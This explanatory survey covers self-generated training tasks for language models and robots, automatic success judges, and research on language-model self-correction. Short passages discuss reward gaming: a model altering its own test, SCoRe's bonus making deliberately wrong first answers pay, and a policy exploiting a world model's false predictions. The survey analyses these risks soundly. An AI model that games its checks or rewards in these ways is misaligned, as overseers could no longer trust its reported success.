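### What people still decide

These systems write far more of their own goals than the website managers or walking robots did. People didn't write the individual problems, and in Absolute Zero they didn't work out the answers either. But people still define what kinds of problems the systems can generate. Zhao and colleagues chose Python programs that always give the same output for the same input, and three kinds of question about them. Huang and colleagues tell the Challenger to write competition mathematics that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. They also chose to test the system without the restriction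 to mathematics, and the results were about as good, so the range of problems can be wider.

People also choose the rule for what is worth practising. The robot dog cannot change the rule that favours tasks on which it is making progress, and the Challenger cannot change the rule that favours questions with 50% agreement over easier ones. Neither system can replace its checker. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a future model might learn how to turn its proposals into problems with checkable answers, which would give it some control over the test. That would be a step towards writing its own requirements, but the model could then cheat by changing the test, as a warehouse robot could if it adjusted its own test for damaged parcels.

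The proposer writes each problem as an exercise. It writes a program that reverses and doubles a list because solving the problem may be good practice, not because it has noticed that someone needs this done. In the terms used for the warehouse robot, each problem is an instrumental goal, and the final goal of becoming a better problem-solver comes from the researchers. Noticing the leak would require a different ability from the warehouse robot, because the leak needs attention whether or not the robot learns anything from dealing with it.

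People also determine whether the training has worked. Huang and colleagues detected the decline in the fourth round by testing the Solver on problems whose answers didn't depend on its vote. The Solver had no such answers during training, so it kept learning from labels that were increasingly wrong.

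## Robots that choose which tasks to practise

A language model practising on Python puzzles can start each one afresh, and an interpreter checks its answers almost immediately. Practice is harder to automate for a robot arm. After the arm knocks a cube off a stack, a person usually has to put the cube back and judge whether the attempt worked. Researchers have started to give both jobs to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. These models also help choose what the robot should try next.

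AutoRT, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, was an early large-scale example. A vision-language model described what a mobile robot's camera saw in an office building, and a language model proposed tasks involving the objects there. The system then checked the proposals against written rules, called a robot constitution. The rules excluded, for example, tasks that involved people, animals or sharp objects. AutoRT directed more than 20 robots at once and recorded about 77,000 attempts. But people controlled the robots remotely in some attempts, and the purpose was to collect varied training data rather than to practise tasks the robots did badly.

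### Practising weak tasks from a fixed list

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a system that concentrates on a robot's weaknesses. A robot arm works at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. The researchers gave it eight tasks in four pairs. The tasks in each pair undo each other, such as putting a cube into the bowl and taking it out again. The arm doesn't have to reset the table after each attempt, because the state it leaves behind is the starting point for another task. Fang and colleagues argue that a robot able to reset the table from any state would already have much of the skill it was supposed to learn.

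The arm starts with some ability at every task. It runs on π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The researchers first trained this model on 50 demonstrations of each task. FIND then repeats five steps:

1. A vision-language model examines an image of the table to determine which tasks in the library are possible. The arm cannot hang up a mug that is already on the tree, for instance.
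2. The program picks one of the possible tasks at random, favouring those with a low recent success rate.
3. The arm attempts the task.
4. The vision-language model compares images from before and after the attempt and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.
5. The program uses this result to update the task's success rate and to train the arm.

If p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at a task, the weight of that task is:

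weight = 1 − p

A small minimum weight keeps mastered tasks in the rotation, so that the system can detect if the arm gets worse at them. The chance of picking a task is its weight divided by the total weight of all the tasks that are currently possible. Suppose there are three:

| Task | Recent success rate | Weight | Chance | Chance if the mug is already on the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the drawer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7% | 17% |
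| Put a cube into the bowl | 0.5 | 0.5 | 36% | 83% |
| Hang up the mug | 0.2 | 0.8 | 57% | – |

This rule gives more practice to tasks the arm fails at, even if the arm isn't getting better at them. If the arm could never hang up the mug, that task would keep a weight of 1 and take up about 63% of the practice, much as a robot rewarded for surprise would keep watching random static. FIND avoids this problem because people chose only tasks the arm could already sometimes do.

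During practice, a smaller network learns to make limited corrections to π0.5's movements, while π0.5 itself stays unchanged. Another network estimates how well the original and corrected movements would turn out, and the arm uses a correction only when the estimated benefit is large enough. The arm improved much less when the researchers removed this check or stopped favouring weak tasks.

With both in place, average success on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9% over five runs. People scored 20 attempts at each task to get these results. In one six-hour practice run of 456 attempts, people had to rearrange the objects 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. The arm had dropped an object in an awkward position in 21 cases, left objects that were hard to separate in seven, and moved something out of reach in two. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

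The fixed library limits what FIND can do about these failures. People wrote the tasks and the rules for when each is possible, and the vision-language model only applies the rules to the scene. The robot can therefore choose to spend more time hanging up the mug, but it can't choose to practise picking up a mug that has landed at an odd angle. It needed that kind of skill to keep working without help. Fang and colleagues suggest that a future version might discover such recovery tasks.

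### A robot that writes its own play tasks

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, did without a fixed list of tasks. In their system, RATs (short for Robotics Agent Teams), language models write programs that control a simulated robot. They start with basic functions for things like finding an object, planning a grasp and closing the gripper. During a period of play, before anyone gives the robot a task, a language model receives a description of the scene, a summary of the robot's skills and the results of recent attempts. It proposes several tasks, and the program scores them:

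score = novelty × 4r(1 − r)

The first part of a task's score is novelty, which depends on how often the robot has tried a skill on an object. After N attempts, novelty is 1/√(N + 1), so a new combination scores 1 and one tried three times scores 0.5. The second part depends on the estimated success rate of the skills the task needs. It peaks at 1 when that rate is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the rate is 0 or 1. R-Zero uses a similar rule to favour questions on which about half the Solver's answers agree.

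The estimate r is deliberately low. In one example, the robot's lifting skill had worked in 5 of 12 uses, or 42%. With so few attempts, the true rate could be much lower, so the program used the bottom of a confidence interval, 19%. The language model had proposed five tasks. The program rejected one, picking up a cloth, because the simulation didn't support it, and scored the other four, which were all new combinations and so had a novelty of 1.

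| Proposed task | r | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the top drawer closed | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the open drawer further out | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |

RATs chose the tissue box. FIND's rule would have given the most weight to putting the cloth in the drawer, a task the robot had no suitable skill for. The robot failed all four attempts to lift the box, but the failure led the system to write a new function for centring its grip on an object.

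The robot can reuse functions like this much later. After it failed to pull a handle on a side table, the system wrote one function to calculate the direction of pull and another to choose a suitable grip. The robot later used both to pull a drawer during play, and then to open a cabinet in the final tests. RATs marks a function as verified after at least three uses with a success rate of 50% or more, and hides it from future plans after at least ten uses with a success rate of 20% or less.

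In one of the two simulators, LIBERO-PRO, a language model even writes the success test. For the task of putting butter on a plate, it writes a formal condition that the butter is on the plate, and the simulator checks whether this is true. RATs therefore supplies more of its own requirements than FIND does. But the simulator's designers decided what "on" means and which other conditions are available. If none of those conditions can express that the butter must not be squashed, the language model cannot include that in the test. The method also relies on the butter's exact position, which the simulator provides but a real robot would have to work out from its cameras.

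Zhang and colleagues tested the skills on tasks that people had set. They report that RATs beat an existing robot-programming agent, CaP-Agent0, by 20.6 percentage points in LIBERO-PRO and by 17.0 points in the other simulator, MolmoSpaces. These gains combine the effect of the skills RATs had from play with the effect of using a team of language models to plan, check and retry during the tests. The researchers separated the two effects by testing each agent with and without the skills. The table gives success rates in per cent.

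| Agent used in the tests | Skills from play | LIBERO-PRO | MolmoSpaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | None | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| CaP-Agent0 | Random play tasks | 24.7 | – |
| CaP-Agent0 | Tasks chosen by score | 32.3 | 25.8 |
| RATs team | None | 36.3 | 32.8 |
| RATs team | Random play tasks | 38.3 | – |
| RATs team | Tasks chosen by score | 44.3 | 38.0 |

Play raised the RATs team's score by 8.0 points in LIBERO-PRO and 5.2 in MolmoSpaces, so most of the reported gain came from the team rather than from play. The choice of play tasks still mattered, because random play added only 2.0 points in LIBERO-PRO. In MolmoSpaces, though, the team's success at picking up objects fell from 45% to 37% when it had the skills from play. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance can suffer when the system reuses a skill that doesn't fit the task.

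The robot did all of its playing in simulation, and the skills it learned transferred only modestly to real hardware. When the researchers gave CaP-Agent0 the LIBERO-PRO skills on a real arm, it picked up and placed a cube in 31 of 80 attempts, up from 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The MolmoSpaces skills helped more clearly on two other tasks, swapping cubes and closing a drawer, where successes rose from 2 to 15 out of 60.

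### Hours of play on real robots

Other projects have run play on a real robot for much longer. *Autonomous Functional Play with Correspondence-Driven Trajectory Warping* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Tether that ran for about 26 hours over four sessions. Its six tasks involved moving a toy pineapple between a table, a shelf and a bowl, and moving the bowl between the table and the shelf. People chose the tasks and gave ten demonstrations of each. To attempt a task, Tether finds points in the current camera images that match important points in a demonstration, such as the rim of the bowl. It then adjusts the demonstrated movement to fit the new positions.

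Tether favours the tasks for which it has collected the fewest successes. If the chosen task isn't possible yet, a vision-language model plans steps to make it possible. For example, the arm can move the pineapple from the shelf to the table only if the pineapple is on the shelf, so the first step may be to put it there. That step is an instrumental goal, which the model infers from the scene. Tether attempts only the first step of a plan, then observes the table again and chooses again.

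The arm succeeded in 1,085 of 1,946 attempts, and people intervened only five times, for a total of about a minute. The researchers then trained new control programs on recordings of the successful attempts. These performed about as well as programs trained on the same number of human demonstrations.

Most of the five interventions were needed because the bowl had landed upside down and Tether had no task for turning it over. Two other times, the arm happened to flip the bowl upright by squeezing it against the shelf. A person might have adopted this as a new technique, but Tether could only go back to its six tasks.

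PlayWorld (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) has no fixed list of tasks. A vision-language model looks at the objects in front of a real arm and writes instructions such as "push the object forward". It sometimes words them unusually, because unfamiliar wording makes the vision-language-action model that controls the arm behave in more varied ways. The system can run for up to eight hours without help. If an object drifts towards the edge of the arm's reach, the vision-language model tells the arm to bring it back. The system thus keeps itself able to continue, like a robot tortoise returning to its charger, although the researchers had instructed the model to look out for drifting objects.

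PlayWorld also doesn't need a record of whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers used 30 hours of its recordings to train a video world model, which predicts the camera images that will follow a given movement. A missed grasp is as useful for this as a successful one. Models trained on human demonstrations, which contained few failures, often predicted that an object would end up in the gripper when the real arm had missed it. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success". They tested 18 control programs on the real robot and found that PlayWorld's predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones (0.88).

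The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a control program inside each kind of world model. The program trained in the model built from human demonstrations learned to exploit that model's false predictions, and its success rate on the real robot fell. Any robot that learns from an automatic judge similarly risks learning to exploit the judge's errors and getting worse at the real task.

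### How reliable the automatic judge is

FIND uses each verdict both to reward the attempt and to choose which tasks to practise, so a mistake affects both. Suppose the arm hangs up the mug in 20% of attempts, but the judge also accepts a quarter of the failures. The recorded success rate is then 40%, and half of the rewards for this task go to failed attempts. In the example with three tasks, the chance of choosing the mug falls from 57% to 50%. The arm would learn bad movements and get less practice at the task it does worst.

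Fang and colleagues found few such mistakes. They tested five vision-language models on 100 pairs of before-and-after images that people had labelled. GPT-5.6 Terra, the model they chose for FIND, got all of them right, and the others scored between 95% and 98%. A perfect score on 100 examples is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. In the five practice runs, the final success rate according to the judge was 70.4%, close to the 71.9% that people found in separate tests.

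Tether's judge, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, was also accurate. Liang and colleagues checked all 1,946 attempts by hand and found that 98.4% of those the judge accepted were real successes. The judge missed about one success in ten. The researchers considered this less serious than accepting a failure, because a missed success only wastes data, while an accepted failure teaches the wrong movement.

The same model did much worse in a broader test. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on scoring 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. A score of 1 means no progress towards the task, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means complete success. The researchers measured how far each model's scores were, on average, from correct scores that people had checked. If three recordings deserve 5, 3 and 1 and a model gives them 4, 3 and 2, its errors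 are 1, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.67.

The best model, RoboReward 8B, did about that well. The researchers had trained it for this purpose, and its average error was 0.665, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5 and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Accuracy also varied greatly between collections of recordings. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one collection but 1.37 on another, so a judge's accuracy in one robot's setup is a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

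Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with rewards from different judges. The table shows its success rate over 20 trials of each task.

| Source of the rewards | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The learning method was the same each time, so the large differences probably come mainly from the rewards. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the person only marked success or failure while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. But the researchers also found in simulation that more accurate judges led to better robots.

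Tether made judging easier by limiting it to a few familiar tasks at one table, providing before-and-after images from three cameras, and requiring only a yes or no. It also helped that the arm succeeded more than half the time. Tether's figures imply that the judge accepted only about 2% of failures. Suppose a judge with the same error rates assessed 1,000 attempts at a harder task on which the arm succeeds 5% of the time, as it did with the toy monkey before training. The judge would accept about 45 of the 50 successes and 19 of the 950 failures. Some 30% of the accepted attempts would then be failures, compared with 1.6% in Tether. An automatic judge's acceptances are therefore least reliable on tasks where the robot usually fails, which are the tasks it most needs to practise.

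Training a judge specifically for robots helps, as RoboReward 8B shows, but most collections of robot recordings contain few failures. Lee and colleagues created more failures by changing the instructions attached to successful recordings. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure when the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short, so the robot appeared to stop before finishing. Without these extra examples, the average error of a smaller version of their model rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

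*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 ways of judging robots and finds that verdicts that are easier to get, earlier and more frequent normally provide less information about whether the robot did the task. A person's judgment is closest to what people want, but it is slow and expensive. Written rules can be very reliable if they describe the task correctly and the system can measure what they refer to. Trained models can judge almost anything, but they may fail in situations unlike their training data. The easiest signals to get, such as how uncertain the robot's control program is about its next movement, come from the program itself and describe it more than the result.

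Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose a way to score a robot's attempts that would need few extra resources. The part of the control program that processes camera images would compare the end of each attempt with the ends of successful demonstrations, and a close match would earn a high reward. People would still specify the task through instructions and demonstrations. The researchers have a working robot arm but haven't yet trained it with this reward. They plan to test near misses, such as a cube that the gripper is still holding above its container. Because the same network would guide the arm and score the result, if it located a cube wrongly, the arm could fail the task and still earn a high reward.

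## Language models that check and correct their own answers

When a language model revises its own answer without outside information about whether it was right, it looks for mistakes using the same knowledge that produced them. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. Correction with outside feedback adds information the model didn't produce, such as a compiler's error message, a test result or a page from a search engine.

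### When a second attempt helps

Revision can repair a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of right answers that revision spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pb

Revision therefore helps only when (1 − p)c is greater than pb. At p = 0.8, c must be more than four times b. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and revision spoils 5% of those right answers, the model loses four. It must then correct more than four of its 20 wrong answers (over 20%) to improve its score.

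Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this requirement grows quickly as a model's starting accuracy rises. To break even, a model that starts at 75% accuracy must repair its wrong answers at 3 times the rate at which it spoils its right ones, and a model that starts at 95% must repair them at 19 times that rate. A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than about 5% of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every mistake.

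Trying again doesn't help either. A model that ignored its first answer and started afresh would, on average, get the same share of questions right, because it would spoil as many answers as it corrected. To improve by revising, the model must at least sometimes recognize which answers need changing.

### Early claims and their flaws

Several early papers reported that language models reasoned better after criticising their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated such tests in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model answered each question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with access to the review. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

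| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |

The last column explains some of the earlier success. In those experiments, a program compared each answer with the answer key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. Correct answers were never revised, so b was zero and revision could not lower accuracy. But this method requires already having the correct answers, in which case the model's answers aren't needed.

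GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly, but only 183 after one revision. Since it started with nine wrong answers, Reitich calculates that the revision changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. When the answer key was used to prevent changes to right answers, GPT-4 corrected four of the nine wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues found another flaw in some studies, which had several copies of a model debate an answer but compared the result with methods that used fewer responses. When both methods used six responses, debate scored 83.2% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among separate answers scored 85.3%. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and the vote scored 88.2%.

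The other flaw was a poor first instruction. One task was to write a text that included 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original instruction didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them. The model was then told to find the missing concepts when it revised the text, so the apparent self-correction depended on people supplying a requirement late. When Huang and colleagues put this requirement in the first instruction, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first attempt, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

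### Training a model to revise

A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training could make intrinsic self-correction work. They first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones, but the model mostly learned to leave its answers alone. When they added examples in which both answers were right, its revisions no longer fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones. A model can do well on such training by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

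Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer, while keeping the first close to what the untrained model would have written. This stops the model from putting all its effort into the first answer. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If α is 2, the reward for the second answer is 3 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both answers are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

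A wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3 in total, while two right answers score only 2. A model could therefore score higher by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign of this on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, where the model's first answers improved. The last two columns of the table convert the published figures into b and c.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First answer right | Revised answer right | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers repaired (c) |
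|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SCoRe | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

The model became somewhat better at correcting wrong answers and much better at keeping right ones. If it had continued to change 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, it would have lost 18 percentage points through revision and gained about six. Kumar and colleagues also trained another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on one set of programming problems and tested it on a different set. Revision raised its score on the second set by 12.2 points, from 52.4% to 64.6%, compared with 3 points before training.

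A model trained with SCoRe can revise its answers without outside feedback, but it learns to do so from outside feedback. During training, a program checked every mathematics answer against the correct one and ran tests on every piece of code.

### Why models overlook errors in their own text

Developers have since trained many reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer and often backtrack partway through with a word like "Wait". Their training usually rewards correct final answers, so it also rewards backtracking that leads to one.

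Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models without this training fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. He put the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message states that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies that the answer is 2. In the other, the model's own reply already contains the false statement and the model has to continue from there. Llama simply ended its reply. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

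blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own text / accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. A negative blind spot means the model corrected its own errors more often than the user's.

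Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without training. The table shows the share of problems that models got right after an error in their own text.

| Model | Ordinary mode | With "Wait" added | Matching reasoning model or mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Tsui traces the problem to their training examples, which mostly show polished answers. In several widely used collections, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "Hold on", whereas typical examples written by reasoning models contain 30 to 170 of them. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

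But Tsui had inserted most of the errors in these tests. When he showed models their own natural mistakes as if a user had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A model may therefore lack the knowledge to recognize most of its real mistakes. His tests also contain only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often a model would change a right answer to a wrong one after "Wait".

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) describes a test that gave a model partly finished solutions, with and without an inserted error, before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the share of faulty solutions that the model continued with "Wait" from 47.1% to 73.7%, and the share of correct ones from 19.9% to 25.4%. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 solutions contained an error, the trained model would write "Wait" after about 74 of the faulty solutions and 229 of the correct ones. Those 229 false alarms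 may waste only time, provided the model then confirms that the step was right.

Counting how often models really revise is also difficult. Experts who examined 60 sentences from the same study concluded that the rate of revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during training. Two language models also labeled these sentences, and one model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. Studies that rely on a language model to label self-correction may therefore get even the direction of change wrong.

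### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models often gain from intrinsic revision, but not reliably. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 openly available models on three kinds of question. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from some correlations). Four of Zhang's results illustrate the break-even condition.

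| Model and test | First answer right | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Repairs needed to break even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 4.0% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 16.3% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 8.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 45.6% | −1.1 |

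Both Llama models corrected 35% of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to correct. The smaller model's large gain is somewhat suspect because its first score was only 17.4%. Llama-2, an older but much larger model, got 62% of its GSM8K sample right in the 2023 tests, which suggests that something about the set-up lowered the smaller model's first score.

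The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang compared five instructions for revising BoolQ answers across 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while urging the model to change its answer made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

A system could also revise selectively. Zhang trained a separate program to predict whether revision would help, using information from the first answer, including the model's confidence. Always revising lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only when the program predicted a benefit raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, the same approach prevented Qwen3-Coder-30B from gaining almost 28 points. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every test was independent of the training.

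*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that revision works best when an answer is easy to check. One task, SAT, asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "A or B" and "not A or C". Finding values that satisfy a long list can be very hard, but checking a proposed set is easy. For instance, if A is true and C is false, the second condition fails. The table compares SAT with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

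| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Exam, first answer | Exam, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro didn't spoil a single right answer on SAT. On the exam, where a model has no simple way to check itself, Gemini Pro spoiled about 27% of its right answers and repaired 16% of its wrong ones. It came out slightly ahead only because most of its first answers were wrong. (The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam.)

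When a task has no single right answer, a model may revise its answer unnecessarily. In Codenames, a game in which players give one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Most of the other models that Stav and colleagues tested improved slightly at the game.

The mistakes that better models still make may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate abilities. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), the study compared three models, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, started at 66% accuracy and corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest started at 94% and corrected only 16.7%. At those rates, GPT-3.5 could change almost 14% of its right answers to wrong ones without lowering its overall accuracy, while the strongest model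 could change only about 1%. The proposed explanation is that strong models already avoid shallow errors, so the ones they still make are deeper.

Repeating self-correction seldom solves the problem. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 improve through refinement, but by less with each round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that, over several rounds, models made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. This happened even when the system collected nine verdicts and revised only if all nine were negative.

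These studies mostly tested smaller models, or ones that developers have since replaced. They are good evidence about when revision tends to help, but weak evidence about how often the best models of late 2026 make their own answers worse by revising them.

### What outside feedback adds

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measures how much models gain from knowing which of their answers are wrong. The researchers told five models whether each answer was right, without revealing the correct one. All five did better than when they judged their own answers, with gains from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. Some of this improvement could be luck, because each question had four options, and a model that knows its first choice is wrong can correct a third of its mistakes by guessing among the other three.

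In practice, the feedback might come from tests that run a piece of code. If the model revises only the programs that fail, b and c each have two parts:

b = share of right programs that fail a test × share of those that revision spoils

c = share of wrong programs that fail a test × share of those that revision repairs

Suppose 80% of a model's programs are right, the tests catch half of the wrong ones, and the model repairs half of those. Accuracy rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points. If the tests never fail a right program, the model keeps the full gain, even though the tests miss half of the wrong programs. But if the tests also fail a tenth of the right programs, and the model breaks half of those, accuracy falls by 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4 points, leaving a net gain of 1 point.

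False alarms are common when a model's own code supplies the tests. *ExeCRE* (2026) compares several such methods on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two of them, TextGrad and ConTested, gave misleading feedback on many programs that were already right, and one left the models below their starting accuracy. ExeCRE estimates how reliable each piece of reference code is and discards tests from code that scores below 0.95. It produced far fewer false alarms, and the programs kept improving over several rounds.

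Outside information can also be worse than none. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a weaker model's solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the weaker model, Mistral, received Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In another of Reitich's tests, a model revised 357 programs that already worked. It broke 28 on its own and 100 when it also received material from another model.

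Revision works well in logic programming, where an answer is a set of formal rules that a computer can run. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) reports an average score of 54.6% for models' first programs and 78.0% when the models could revise them. Some faulty programs still passed the system's check.

### Long tasks and unnoticed mistakes

An agent working on a long task may build on an early mistake for hours. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it catches and repairs 80% of its mistakes straight away, only 0.2% of steps leave a mistake uncorrected, and its chance of finishing with none uncorrected is about 82%.

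Language-model agents are fairly good at correcting their mistakes when they get a clear signal that something is wrong. *ASIWorld* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents gather food, craft tools, build and fight. Every agent that began to starve eventually found food and ate. Every builder whose site the program rejected eventually found a valid one, though agents often needed many attempts to recover from such errors. They did much worse when no error message prompted them. They prepared incompletely, left out final steps, and lost track of details in instructions they had read early on.

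*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes, from three kinds of long task, that agents rarely notice their first mistake and seldom recover from it. The paper's discussion has a placeholder where the rates should be, so the size of the effect is unclear. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which agents, much like Tsui's models, were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising external ones.

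Earlier mistakes can also cause new ones, because the agent reads the record of its own work before each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that this may explain roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks in text). These figures are rough because they come from searching descriptions of failures for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress.

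### The argument from Tarski

Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025), in *Generalising from Self-Produced Data*, argue that there is a limit to self-checking that no improvement in current language models would remove. They base this on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski:

1. A language cannot define truth for its own sentences. That takes a metalanguage, a richer language for talking about the first one.
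2. A language model does all its reasoning at the same level as the text it learned from, so it has no metalanguage.
3. A language model therefore cannot establish that a statement is true or false. It cannot reject even "1 + 1 = 328" as false, only as very improbable.

Tarski's result is correct. Suppose a language could describe its own sentences and had a word "true" that applied correctly to all of them. Someone could then write "This sentence is not true". That sentence would be true exactly when it was not true, so no consistent language can contain such a word.

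But this rules out only a definition of truth that covers every sentence in the language, and doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular sentence. A pocket calculator has no metalanguage, but it can show that 1 + 1 is not 328 by adding the numbers. Arithmetic can even define truth for limited groups of its own sentences, including all simple sums. A model that checks a SAT answer condition by condition doesn't need a general definition of truth either.

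The second step is also doubtful, because it rests on a confusion between how a model computes and what its text is about. English sentences can describe other English sentences, and a model can write that its previous sentence was false. It can also translate a claim into a formal language and send it to a program that checks proofs. Such judgments may be unreliable, but we can't infer from Tarski's theorem how often they will be wrong.

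A logical barrier probably doesn't explain these results. Such a barrier would apply equally to a false statement in the user's text and the same statement in the model's own text, and it would not nearly disappear when someone adds the word "Wait". Even these corrections are only probable judgments, as Alhajir and colleagues could point out, but a model can benefit from revision without certainty if it repairs enough wrong answers for each right one it spoils.

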